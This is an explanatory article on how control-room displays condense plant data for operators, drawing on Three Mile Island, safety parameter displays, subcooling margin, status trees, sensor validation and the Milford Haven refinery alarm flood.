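# Operator displays for large AI-controlled industrial plants

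## What plant operators watch, and what a condensed display must do

An operator display is a panel or screen that people use to judge the state of an industrial plant they cannot see directly. In a nuclear power station, an oil refinery or a chemical works, the process runs inside closed vessels and pipes, and the crew sits some distance away in a control room. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and valve positions. Computers use these measurements to keep the process steady. The crew monitors the process, starts and stops equipment, and steps in when something goes wrong.

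A large plant reports tens of thousands of values, sometimes more than a hundred thousand, to a handful of people. Since the 1970s, designers have looked for displays that represent many measurements with a few items on the screen. The difficulty is doing this without leaving out a reading that would have changed an operator's mind.

The core crew in an American nuclear control room is a reactor operator, who handles the reactor and its coolant; a balance-of-plant operator, who handles the steam and turbine side; and a senior reactor operator, who directs them. In a refinery, a board operator looks after several process units from a desk, under a shift supervisor. Both kinds of plant also have field operators, who walk the site and can inspect a pump when the control room operators ask.

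### From sensor to screen

A temperature reading starts with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that sits in a pipe and produces a tiny voltage. A transmitter converts the voltage into a standard signal and sends it down a cable to a cabinet. There an input card turns the signal into a number, and a controller compares the number with the target and calculates how far to open a valve. An output card sends that command back to the plant. The temperature reading also goes over a network to a database, under a name such as TI-204, and from there to every screen that includes the name.

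Engineers call that name a tag, and they also use the word for the measurement point, meaning one sensor reading or equipment state that the control system records. The control system is the set of computers that run these control loops and feed the operators' screens. In process plants it is usually a distributed control system, with controllers spread around the site. Maqbool, Al-Mansour and Joshi count five main control rooms and numerous auxiliary rooms in the field at Kuwait's Mina Al-Ahmadi refinery. In a few plants, a learned controller, whose rule came from machine learning, now determines some of the valve positions.

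Alarms and interlocks use the same kind of measurement. An alarm is a message that appears when a tag crosses a limit. An interlock is a separate protective function that stops or blocks equipment at a fixed limit, whatever the controller or the operator does.

Any link in this chain can fail, but the operator sees only the display at the end of it. A thermocouple can break, or a stalled network can leave an old reading on the screen as if it were new.

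*Development and validation of the interactive unit start-up procedure*, by Tuchkov, Povarov and colleagues, gives counts for Novovoronezh II, a Russian nuclear plant with VVER-1200 reactors. The database of the unit's control system has about 170,000 signals, spread over more than 1,500 screen pages, and the control room consoles have over 700 alarms as well. An operator's workplace there typically has two displays, one of which is taken up by graphs and alarms, so the operator has only the other for viewing the 1,500 pages. Looking at each page once for five seconds would take about two hours.

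Rosatom's *Novovoronezh NPP Launched AI-Based Unique Digital Operator Assistant* gives a much smaller figure for the same site, more than 12,000 sensors. The two numbers need not conflict, because a control system records far more than sensor readings. One pump, for example, can have separate signals for running, stopped, faulty and under local control. Tuchkov and colleagues were arguing for a new support system, so they had a reason to stress overload, but a count of database entries is hard to exaggerate.

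Refineries reach similar sizes. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, engineers at Kuwait's national refining company, report that an expansion of the Mina Abdullah refinery added 33 process units, 90,000 field instruments and 200,000 alarm points. After start-up, the five operators of one sub-system each received more than 450 alarms an hour, or about one every eight seconds.

In the United States, the Port Arthur refinery had 40,000 inputs and outputs (the connections through which a control system reads sensors and commands equipment), according to Control Global's *Total refinery tames alarms with help from Honeywell*. Its 18 process units shared ten operator consoles, or about 4,000 connections per console. Control Engineering's *Contemporary control rooms* describes a modernisation at the Norco refinery in Louisiana that covered eight units with 6,000 inputs and outputs and 636 control valves.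 The figures vary partly because the plants differ in size and age, and partly because the sources count different things (signals, instruments, connections), so they indicate an order of magnitude but can't be used to rank the plants.

### Fixed panels and changing screens

Until the late 1970s, each reading had its own instrument, mounted in its own place on a wall or desk. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) describes such a room, drawing on a paper about the Kursk nuclear plant in Russia. The room had over 8,000 displays and controls, including more than 1,000 alarm tiles (small labelled windows that light up), 700 indicators and recorders, and more than 2,000 switches.

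Idaho National Laboratory's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes in the Human Systems* (2013), written largely by researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway, lists several unplanned advantages of panels with fixed gauges, alarm tiles and controls. Four needles pointing to twelve o'clock are quicker to take in than four numbers. Each alarm tile is always in the same spot, so an experienced operator can recognise patterns of lit tiles. Each control also has a fixed location, so everyone can tell roughly what a colleague is doing from where that colleague is standing.

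Process plants gave up long control panels before nuclear plants did. Control Global's *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker* recounts how distributed control systems, from the 1980s on, shrank the panels to fifteen-inch monitors, and how plants tried to make up for the lost overview with more monitors and more alarms. A plant could easily go from 150 alarm light boxes to more than 2,000 software alarms. American nuclear plants changed far more slowly. *A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control* (LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues, 2015) notes that in 2015 none of the country's 99 operating reactors had completed a full control room modernisation, and that most control rooms were still largely analog, with digital equipment scattered among the old instruments.

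Designers mostly copied the old panels onto the new screens. They usually used a mimic display, a diagram of pipes, pumps and valves with the readings beside them. This is a natural way to show how the plant is connected, but it condenses very little because each component keeps its own symbol and number. One large diagram becomes hundreds of small ones, and the operator has to find the right one before reading it.

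It is not settled whether screens make the work harder overall. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which a digital control room reduced the mental effort of collecting and combining information but required effort to manage the interface and introduced new errors, such as wrong mouse clicks and picking the wrong item. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a field study that followed eleven operators for about 88 hours in a more computerised nuclear plant, also concluded that such rooms demand more knowledge of the interface.

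### What the operator needs from a display

Operators use a display to monitor the plant, detect problems, diagnose them and act. A display that works well for one of these tasks can work badly for another.

Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design* reports a study at two Canadian nuclear plants, which found that monitoring during normal operation was closer to problem solving than to waiting for an alarm. Operators removed or reduced meaningless changes on the interface, made important items stand out, and created information that the designers had not provided. For this they need trends and expected values, chosen to suit the day's work. Tuchkov and colleagues similarly say that operators want a changing set of graphs at hand, and that no rule fixes how many.

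To detect a problem, an operator must notice that something has left its normal course, so each reading needs a reference beside it. A bare "71.3" is useless to anyone who does not remember that it should be 68. To diagnose the problem, the operator must find its cause, which requires several measurements, the physical relations between them, and some reason to trust or distrust each sensor. Lin and colleagues describe simulator studies in which crews sometimes coped with faulty indications, but made errors when they misunderstood the state of the plant, were busy with other work, and failed to consider that the instrument might be at fault.

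To act, an operator needs the control itself, the current state of the equipment, the limits that apply and prompt evidence that the action worked. These can be scattered. When starting up a reactor from a paper procedure at Novovoronezh, for example, the operator had to look through several screen pages, with the operating instructions open alongside, to judge whether the equipment was ready for the next step.

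### Six ways to condense

The simplest way to condense a display is to select a few important measurements and leave the rest on deeper pages, much as a car's dashboard shows speed and fuel but not the pressure in each tyre. The main display then omits every other measurement, including any that an unforeseen accident makes important.

A filtered display shows an item only when it meets a condition, as an alarm does, instead of always showing a fixed list. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) gives the example of a car dashboard, where the low-pressure warning comes on when a tyre needs attention. A filter hides everything still within its limits, so operators can't see a slow drift until it reaches a limit. The limits can also be badly chosen. At Mina Abdullah, the alarm count fell more than thirtyfold after Al-Mutairi and colleagues reviewed the alarms.

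A display can also compute a physical quantity, such as the flow into a tank minus the flow out. The result should match the rate at which the contents grow; if it does not, there is a leak or a bad meter. Showing only the result hides the separate flows and any errors in them that cancel.

Arranging keeps the numbers but places them so that they form a regular shape when the plant is normal and an irregular one when it is disturbed. The wall of needle gauges did roughly this by accident. Operators mostly lose precision and any relation between measurements that the designer did not think to draw.

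Computing a statistic condenses the readings further. The display might show an average, or one figure for how unusual the current readings are compared with months of normal running. This can reduce a hundred tags to a single line on a chart, but the line doesn't show which measurement moved or what the movement means physically.

Lastly, a person or a program can describe the plant in words, such as "Feedwater pump B has stopped and the level is falling." This is quick to read, but it leaves out how large the changes are, how uncertain the information is, and anything the writer considered unimportant.

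### Three tests, and ten thermometers

A display is condensed if it shows far fewer items than the measurements it summarizes. It is informative if plant states that call for different actions look different on it. It is safe to act on if it stays correct, or shows that it may be wrong, when sensors, software or automation fail.

Suppose ten thermometers sit at different points in a catalyst bed that should run at 200 °C. The screen shows only their average and raises an alarm at 210 °C. This display is condensed because it reduces ten readings to one number.

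Now one spot begins to overheat. Its thermometer climbs to 260 while the other nine stay at 200, so the average is 206, which looks normal. The hot spot would have to reach 300 before the alarm sounded, because each thermometer contributes only a tenth of the average. The display is not informative, because an operator who sees only 206 does not know to cut the feed or increase the cooling.

Suppose instead that the bed is healthy but one of its ten thermometers breaks and reads zero. The displayed average drops from 200 to 180. The operator adds heat until the screen shows 200 again, but the nine working thermometers now read about 222. The display was also unsafe to act on in this case, because nothing on it indicated that the average might be wrong.

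Replacing the average with the median, the middle value of the ten, would keep the broken thermometer from distorting the figure, but it would also hide the hot spot. *Indicator system for advanced nuclear plant control complex*, a patent, describes a system that compares sensors to validate their outputs and shows the operator one representative figure. That is sensible when several sensors measure the same thing, but when they measure different places, the outlier may be the only reading worth looking at. Showing the lowest, average and highest readings would work better here, and would still reduce ten numbers to three. The operator could recognize 260 as a hot spot and zero as a broken instrument, but would still miss a thermometer that failed at a plausible 230.

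### Situation awareness, and how experimenters measure it

A display can pass all three tests and still leave its operator confused. Researchers therefore also measure situation awareness, which is how well the operator knows what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next.

The standard method uses a simulator, ideally a full-scope one that reproduces the whole plant and its control room. While a crew works through an accident, the experimenters freeze the simulation at chosen moments, normally hide the displays, and ask questions such as whether the pressuriser level has risen, fallen or stayed the same over the last few minutes. They can then score the answers against the simulator's data instead of relying on how well informed the operators feel. The best-known general version is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. SACRI, the Situation Awareness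 Control Room Inventory, adapts the idea to process plants.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a January 2026 *Human Factors* review of earlier reviews, found more evidence of validity for this kind of questioning than for the alternatives, but also complaints that it is awkward to use. The stops interrupt the work, and the questions test memory even though the display is meant to spare operators from having to remember.

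Measurements of situation awareness depend heavily on what the experimenters ask. The Halden paper *Evaluating situation awareness in the control room* criticizes existing questionnaires for concentrating on whether readings are rising or falling. Its own measure adds questions about safety functions and main systems such as coolant and power supply. In a control room evaluation, the crews' understanding of the safety functions and their understanding of the main readings developed differently during a scenario. A display could plausibly improve one without changing the other.

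A high score does not guarantee good operation either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Careful experimenters therefore also score what operators do. For their pilot study, LeBlanc and colleagues had process experts list beforehand what a crew should achieve in each scenario and weight each step by importance. An observer then marked each step as done or missed while software recorded the time, so a crew that fully understood the accident but closed a valve too late would lose marks.

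## Three Mile Island and the safety parameter display

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours while its operators worried that it had too much. Most of the readings that should have shown them their mistake were available, but they were scattered among hundreds of others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring every nuclear plant to install a safety parameter display, a summary of the few readings that matter most in an emergency.

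The plant's second unit was a pressurised-water reactor. In this type, pumps push water through the core, where it picks up heat, and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. The reactor's water must stay liquid at around 300 °C, so the plant keeps it at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The pressuriser, a tank partly full of water with steam above it, maintains that pressure. A relief valve above the steam opens if the pressure gets too high.

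Shortly after four in the morning, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor rose and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, although radioactive decay kept producing heat. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at thirteen seconds, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

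### What the crew saw

A panel light indicated that the electric power holding the relief valve open had gone off, and the crew assumed that the valve had shut. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found that the light showed only the command to close. It looked the same whether or not the valve had closed, so operators could not safely rely on it.

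The hot drain pipe below the valve was further evidence that steam was escaping. One emergency procedure gave 200 °F (93 °C) as the sign of an open valve, but the pipe had been running warm for some time because of a small leak, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered normal readings of just over 200 °F. He recalled seeing about 230 °F that morning, which he put down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285 °F (about 140 °C). Zewe's explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes, but a trend of the pipe temperature, drawn beside the curve for a pipe cooling down, would have shown him that it no longer fitted.

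The most damaging reading in the accident was an accurate one, the water level in the pressuriser. Operators used it to judge how much water the whole reactor system held. This normally works because the pressuriser is the only part of the system that contains steam. Everything else is full, so a leak elsewhere lowers the pressuriser's level. In this accident, the hole was at the top of the pressuriser, and water moved towards it. From about five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor itself began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the system emptied.

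Emergency pumps had started automatically two minutes into the accident, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators had learned in training not to fill the system completely, because pressure is then hard to control. When they saw the level rising, they shut down one pump and cut the other to less than a tenth of the original flow. According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would not have been damaged if they had left the pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

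George Kunder, the plant's technical superintendent, arrived at 4:45 a.m. and found the water level very high and the pressure low, a combination he had never seen. Each reading had a familiar meaning and its own gauge, but no display in the control room showed the two together.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Even in normal operation, the alarms were a poor guide; a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, said later. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale.

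Another failure went unnoticed at first because the operators missed two small indicator lights. The emergency pumps that should have supplied the steam generators were running, but a closed valve blocked each of the two lines. Each valve had a light showing that it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay did not affect the outcome much, but it occupied the crew while the larger problem worsened.

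By the time someone closed a backup valve at 6:22, part of the core was above the water and the fuel had begun to break up.

The displays were only partly to blame. The Kemeny Commission also faulted the training, the written procedures, the management and the NRC itself, and a crew with better training might have read the same panel correctly. But another crew had already made much the same mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with the emergency water supply. Nothing serious followed, because they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been at only 9 percent power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power might well uncover the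 core, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the plants what operators should do.

### Five functions instead of thousands of faults

*Experience in the review of utility control room design review* traces the safety parameter display to the inquiries that followed the accident. The Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and ignoring people. The NRC's own special inquiry, which produced the Rogovin report, called for better displays and better control room design. An NRC task force recommended that plants install safety parameter displays.

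The NRC approved the requirement for a safety parameter display at all plants in November 1980, in its report NUREG-0737. NUREG-0696, published in 1981, defined the display in more detail. Nuclear Engineering International's *Using SPDS to bring Soviet designed reactors closer to Western level safety* quotes its main purpose, the rapid detection of abnormal conditions. The NRC judged each plant against Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737, issued in December 1982, which called for a concise display of critical variables from which operators could quickly and reliably determine whether the plant was safe. The *Standard Review Plan*, the guide used by NRC reviewers, added that the display should help a crew decide whether to act, in time to prevent damage to the core. The NRC also told plants not to delay the display until they had finished the longer review of the whole control room.

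Supplement 1 organised the display around five critical safety functions, which a crew must maintain whatever has gone wrong. A nuclear plant has an enormous number of possible faults, and a procedure written for a particular fault is useful only once the crew has identified it, which the crew at Three Mile Island had not done. But a crew can see that the core is losing its cooling, and add water, before anyone knows which valve is responsible.

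Each plant chose its own measurements for each function. The following are typical for a pressurised-water reactor, and each function is listed with a related sign from the 1979 accident.

| Safety function | Typical measurements | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity control (keeping the chain reaction under control) | Neutron level and its rate of change, control rod positions | Neutron count above normal at 4:20 |
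| Core cooling and heat removal | Temperature above the core, subcooling margin, steam generator level, feedwater flow | Steam generators dry after 1 minute 45 seconds; coolant boiling after 5½ minutes |
| Reactor coolant system integrity | Coolant pressure, pressuriser level, relief valve position, drain-pipe temperature | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe |
| Radioactivity control | Radiation in the containment building, the steam lines and the exhaust stack | Periodic alarms in the first two hours, then a steep rise after 6:00 |
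| Containment conditions | Pressure, temperature, water in the sump, hydrogen | High water in the sump at 4:11 |

The right-hand column relies on hindsight, and some of these signs are ambiguous by themselves. A high neutron count, for example, does not obviously suggest steam in the core. But by 4:20 something was wrong with four of the five functions, and on the actual panels the signs were scattered among all the other indicators.

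### Subcooling margin

The most useful new number on many of these displays was the subcooling margin, which is how far the coolant is from boiling:

**subcooling margin = saturation temperature at the measured pressure − coolant temperature**

Saturation temperature is the boiling point, which rises with pressure. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 345 °C in a reactor at 15.5 megapascals (MPa), around normal operating pressure. To find the margin, the computer looks up the boiling point at the measured pressure in a standard table of steam properties, then subtracts the measured coolant temperature.

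Suppose the coolant starts at 320 °C and 15.5 MPa. Water at that pressure boils at about 345 °C, so the margin to boiling is about 25 °C. The relief valve then sticks open, the pressure falls to 7 MPa and the coolant cools to 285 °C. Water at 7 MPa boils at about 286 °C, so the margin is now about 1 °C.

An operator looking only at the temperature gauge would see a drop of 35 °C, which looks like good news after a shutdown. But the boiling point has dropped by 59 °C over the same period. The two readings can also combine in other ways:

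| Pressure | Boiling point | Coolant temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 MPa | 345 °C | 320 °C | 25 °C |
| 15.5 MPa | 345 °C | 285 °C | 60 °C |
| 7 MPa | 286 °C | 285 °C | 1 °C |
| 7 MPa | 286 °C | 250 °C | 36 °C |

A reading of 285 °C occurs in both the safest and the most dangerous states in the table. A pressure of 7 MPa is almost as ambiguous, since the margin to boiling can be 36 °C or 1 °C. An operator can't tell these cases apart from either gauge alone, because whether water boils depends on both temperature and pressure. The operator could work out the margin by hand from a printed steam table, but would have to remember to do so while a hundred alarms were sounding, and repeat the calculation every minute. The computed margin combines the two readings into one number that still shows the difference the operator needs to act on.

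Checking the margin also helps operators avoid the mistake about the pressuriser. If the level is high and the margin is good, there is plenty of water, but if the level is high and there is no margin, steam may be forming elsewhere and pushing water up into the pressuriser. Emergency procedures written after the accident therefore require operators to check the margin as well as the level before they cut back the emergency water.

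The margin can also be wrong. Near 7 MPa the boiling point changes by nearly 1 °C for every 0.1 MPa, so a pressure sensor that reads 0.2 MPa too high adds about 2 °C to the margin. This can make boiling water look slightly subcooled, so plants require a margin well above zero. The location of the temperature sensor matters too, because if the main pumps stop, the water in a pipe outside the reactor may be much cooler than the water leaving the core.

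The margin to boiling is the coolant's boiling point minus its temperature. Once the coolant is boiling, the margin stays close to zero however much water remains. At Three Mile Island, a display of this margin would have warned the crew within six minutes, then barely changed for well over an hour as the reactor emptied. To follow that part of the accident, a crew needs to know the temperature just above the core and, preferably, the water level in the reactor vessel. If the water drops below the top of the fuel, steam passing the hot metal becomes hotter than the boiling point and the computed margin turns negative.

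### Status trees

A status tree is a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about one safety function, ending in a colour. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it is outside its normal state, and the crew may decide whether to respond at once. Orange requires prompt action, and red requires immediate action, ahead of other work.

Westinghouse, which built many American reactors, used such trees in its emergency procedures, with six functions where the NRC had five. Its tree for core cooling runs roughly as follows, with typical limits:

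1. The computer checks the thermocouples just above the core. If they read more than about 650 °C, the fuel is overheating and the result is red.
2. If they are cooler than that, it compares the subcooling margin with the required minimum. A sufficient margin gives green, and the tree ends there.
3. If the margin is too small and at least one main coolant pump is running, the water level in the vessel decides the result. Enough water gives yellow, too little gives orange.
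4. If no pump is running, the computer checks the level and also whether the thermocouples are below about 370 °C. The result is yellow if both are satisfactory, orange if one is not, and red if neither is.

The computer repeats this for every tree as new readings arrive. The crew sees a row of coloured boxes and can open any box to see its whole tree, with the path through it lit up. An operator who wonders why core cooling is yellow can find the answer in a few seconds and check it against the gauges.

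Setting aside that the plant was not a Westinghouse design and had no vessel level instrument, the heat removal tree would have turned red in 1979, because the steam generators had no feedwater and were dry within two minutes. The core cooling tree would have turned yellow a few minutes later, when the coolant began to boil with the main pumps still running. The crew would rightly have dealt with the red tree first and opened the blocked valves sooner, but this would have made little difference. After that, only the yellow core cooling status would have remained, and the crew would have been allowed to use their judgement in responding to it.

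A yellow box for core cooling, traceable to a missing subcooling margin, would still have been an improvement, because it would have contradicted the crew's belief that the reactor had too much water. But the crew might not have turned the pumps back up, since they explained away several other warnings that morning.

The trees also leave out a lot of detail. A box stays green while a margin falls from 60 °C to 30 °C, so a crew watching only the boxes won't see the change. Designers therefore usually put trends of the main readings beside the colours. Both the colours and the trends depend on the sensors, and a green box computed from a broken thermocouple is worse than no box because it can mislead the crew.

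### Checking the sensors

Signal validation is the step that deals with this. Before the computer uses a reading, it compares it with others that should agree.

Four sensors measuring the same pressure might read 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 and 9.5 MPa. Their plain average is 7.65 MPa, at which water boils at about 292 °C. With the coolant at 285 °C, a display using that average would show a margin of 7 °C below boiling, but the true margin is about 1 °C. A validation routine measures how far each reading lies from the middle of the group, rejects the fourth because it is outside an agreed tolerance, and averages the other three. The display then shows a margin of 1 °C and marks the fourth sensor as failed.

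If there are only two sensors and they read 7.0 and 9.5, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which. The display should show both readings and mark the pressure as doubtful, usually with a different colour or a symbol beside the number. Everything calculated from that pressure must also be marked as doubtful. If the margin depends on it, the core cooling box should turn to a colour that means "unknown" instead of staying green.

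If the tolerance is too tight, healthy sensors fail the test during a fast change because some respond a little later than others, and the screen fills with question marks just when the crew needs it. A tolerance that is too loose lets a slowly drifting sensor pass the test.

Agreement between sensors proves little if they share a cause of error. Three transmitters with the same wrong calibration will outvote a correct one. At Three Mile Island, comparing the pressuriser level sensors with each other would have confirmed the misleading level, because the level really was high. The relief valve light needed a different check that compared the command to close with the temperature of the drain pipe and the falling pressure. A display could then have marked the valve as "closed?" and given the crew a reason to shut the backup valve.

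### How the displays did in practice

The early results were poor. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports a survey of six plants, three of which had serious trouble keeping the display available. Some systems broke down altogether. Others produced invalid or unreliable data, and the inspectors considered them non-functional because operators "justifiably" avoided using them. The plants kept no records of failures, so the inspectors had to rely on comments from users and technical staff, such as "The system has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure."

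The evidence from the six plants was verbal and the sample was small, but a larger series of audits also found widespread shortcomings. *Safety parameter display systems*, a ten-year review in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, covers the inspections that NRC staff began in 1985. By 1988 they had carried out about 50 audits and issued more than 80 safety evaluations. About 70 percent of the displays that plants had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement of Supplement 1.

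The 70 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because a display could fail by missing a single requirement and still be useful. According to the same review, the audits found no serious safety concerns. The audits also measured compliance and reliability, not whether a crew recognised an accident sooner with the display than without it. Testing that requires simulator trials with operators. But the figures show that plants were willing to call a display finished when it was not.

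Part of the explanation is that Supplement 1 did not require plants to build the display to the standard of safety equipment, with duplicate hardware that could survive a single failure. It did require crews to train for emergencies both with and without the display. The lower standard was a sensible compromise, since the old gauges remained and the new computers could be installed sooner. But it also meant that a display intended for emergencies could be less reliable than the instruments it summarised. Operators who have seen the display be wrong a few times during ordinary shifts are unlikely to turn to it in an accident.

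The NRC responded by explaining the existing requirements instead of tightening them. In 1989 it published NUREG-1342, a status report on how the industry had installed the displays. The report described designs the NRC staff had accepted and features they had rejected. James Partlow, an associate director at the NRC, sent it to the plants with a checklist. The NRC's *Control Room Design*, a history of these post-accident measures, confirms that NUREG-1342 added no requirements to those in Supplement 1.

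In 1990 the NRC counted 13,665 of the 13,863 applicable measures from its Three Mile Island action plan as complete, or about 99 percent. But its staff were reconciling conflicting records of which safety parameter displays were in place, and had not yet settled the status of the displays for the two units at Farley, in Alabama.

The safety parameter display nevertheless spread abroad. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Russian, Ukrainian and Western specialists jointly reviewed the instruments in Soviet-designed reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they found the instruments of the RBMK, the Chernobyl type, insufficient by Western standards. The VVER, the family to which the Novovoronezh reactors belong, mostly had sound designs but ageing equipment. By then Westinghouse had developed a generic, NRC-approved safety parameter display that engineers could adapt to a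 particular plant's measurements.

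## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, fifteen years after the Three Mile Island accident, flammable liquid escaped and exploded at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators had kept pumping the liquid into a vessel that could not drain because its outlet valve was shut, though their screens showed the valve as open. Before the explosion, alarms arrived faster than anyone could read them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated.

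An alarm list summarizes the state of a plant by showing only the readings that are outside their limits. It is usually short because most readings are within their limits most of the time. At the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, so many readings went outside their limits at once that the list became too long to be useful.

### From the lightning to the explosion

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how the trouble began with a thunderstorm on a Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, which supplied the units downstream, and the storm also disturbed several of those units. During the morning, the crews shut down everything in the cracking complex except the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

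That unit included a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. The control valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom of the column had stuck shut, and liquid kept flowing in. Once the column was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, a tall burner for surplus gas.

A knock-out drum in the line to the flare was designed to catch any liquid before it reached the flame. The drum received far more liquid than it could hold, and some entered an outlet pipe meant for gas. The pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded. The Joint Research Centre of the European Commission gives the time of the explosion as 13:23, about five hours after the first disturbances.

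The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to cool the neighbouring vessels and let the fires burn. The fires went out on Tuesday evening. HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that the explosion injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage.

Besides the displays, HSE blamed poor maintenance of valves and instruments, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when the crew should have shut it down.

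### What the operators had to work with

The false valve indication at Milford Haven, which showed a closed valve as open, resembles the one at Three Mile Island, where a light suggested that an open relief valve had closed. In both accidents, the operators could have caught the error by comparing the valve's indicated position with other readings.

If 60 cubic metres of liquid an hour enter a column and none leaves, 30 cubic metres of free space will fill in half an hour. An inflow of 60 and an outlet valve marked open each look normal when they are shown on separate pages. An operator who sees both on one page, along with an outflow of zero, has good reason to send someone to check the valve.

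HSE found that the refinery's display graphics lacked the necessary process overviews. Its investigators recommended overviews that include, where appropriate, summaries of the mass and volume entering and leaving the process.

The alarms made matters worse. According to *Better alarm handling*, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had needed a minute to read an alarm, find the right page and respond, the pair would have dealt with 22 of the 275.

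HSE concluded that there were too many alarms and that the refinery had prioritised them poorly. A warning about the flare drum appeared among messages that needed no urgent response. The investigators wanted operators to be able to distinguish safety-critical alarms, including those for the flare system, from the rest. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, similarly advises in its summary of the accident that plants should document the response each alarm requires and have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor.

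IChemE's summary also recommends that a critically high level in a flare drum should promptly trigger a process that removes liquid fast enough to prevent an overflow. This is sensible because the drum's safety would then not depend on an operator noticing one alarm among hundreds.

### How many alarms are too many

Three documents set the usual limits. *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, comes from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is the American standard, ISA-18.2. The international standard, IEC 62682 (2022), has the same title and grew out of the American one.

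| Document | Average in normal operation | During an upset |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Less than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes |
| ISA-18.2 | About 1 in 10 minutes | More than 10 in 10 minutes is a flood |
| IEC 62682 | About 1 in 10 minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes |

The EEMUA and IEC figures come from a comparison by IChemE (2021), and both bodies have since revised their documents. The IEC's second edition (December 2022) made only minor technical changes, so its limits are probably the same. EEMUA's fourth edition (November 2024) is a more thorough revision. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a new structure, terminology aligned with the standards and new material on remote sites. A company that writes EEMUA's limits into a contract should take them from the new edition.

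IChemE defines an alarm flood as beginning when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage, for example ten in ten minutes, and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the ending threshold is lower, a rate that hovers around ten counts as one flood rather than a series of short ones.

Milford Haven's final rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, or 25 times the limit. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. After one incident there, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about one every five seconds.

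Each operator at the Mina Abdullah refinery received more than 450 alarms an hour, or about 75 every ten minutes. The rate fell thirtyfold after the refinery's alarm review, which implies about 15 an hour, still more than double the recommended average of six.

A plant can also have alarm floods while its average alarm rate stays within the limit. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and 100 of those could arrive in a single ten-minute burst. Plants therefore also need to track the peak rate and the time spent in flood. The limits apply to each operator's console, so a company can meet them by adding consoles and staff, but this splits the information about an accident among more people, who then have to piece it together.

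### Cutting the list down

Plants start with rationalisation, a review in which engineers and operators ask what the operator should do about each alarm, what happens if nobody responds, and how long the operator has to act. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, the message may still belong in a log, but it should not sound an alarm.

The time available also determines the limit at which the alarm should sound:

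**highest safe alarm limit = level at which harm begins − rate of rise × time needed to respond**

If a tank's level can rise by 1.5 percent a minute and an operator needs ten minutes to stop the inflow, the alarm must sound at 85 percent or lower to prevent an overflow at 100 percent. An alarm at 95 percent would give the operator just over three minutes.

The reviewers then give each remaining alarm a priority, based on how bad the consequence is and how soon it will occur. A common target is about 80 percent low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. Operators can use the priorities to decide where to begin, but they still have the same number of alarms. At Milford Haven's final rate, they would have received a dozen high-priority alarms every ten minutes even with this distribution.

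Some alarms repeat because a reading hovers near its limit. A level that wobbles between 79.5 and 80.5 percent sets off an alarm at 80 on every upward swing. Engineers can add a deadband, a margin by which the reading must fall below the limit before the alarm clears. With a deadband of 2 percent, the alarm sounds once at 80 and stays on until the level drops below 78.

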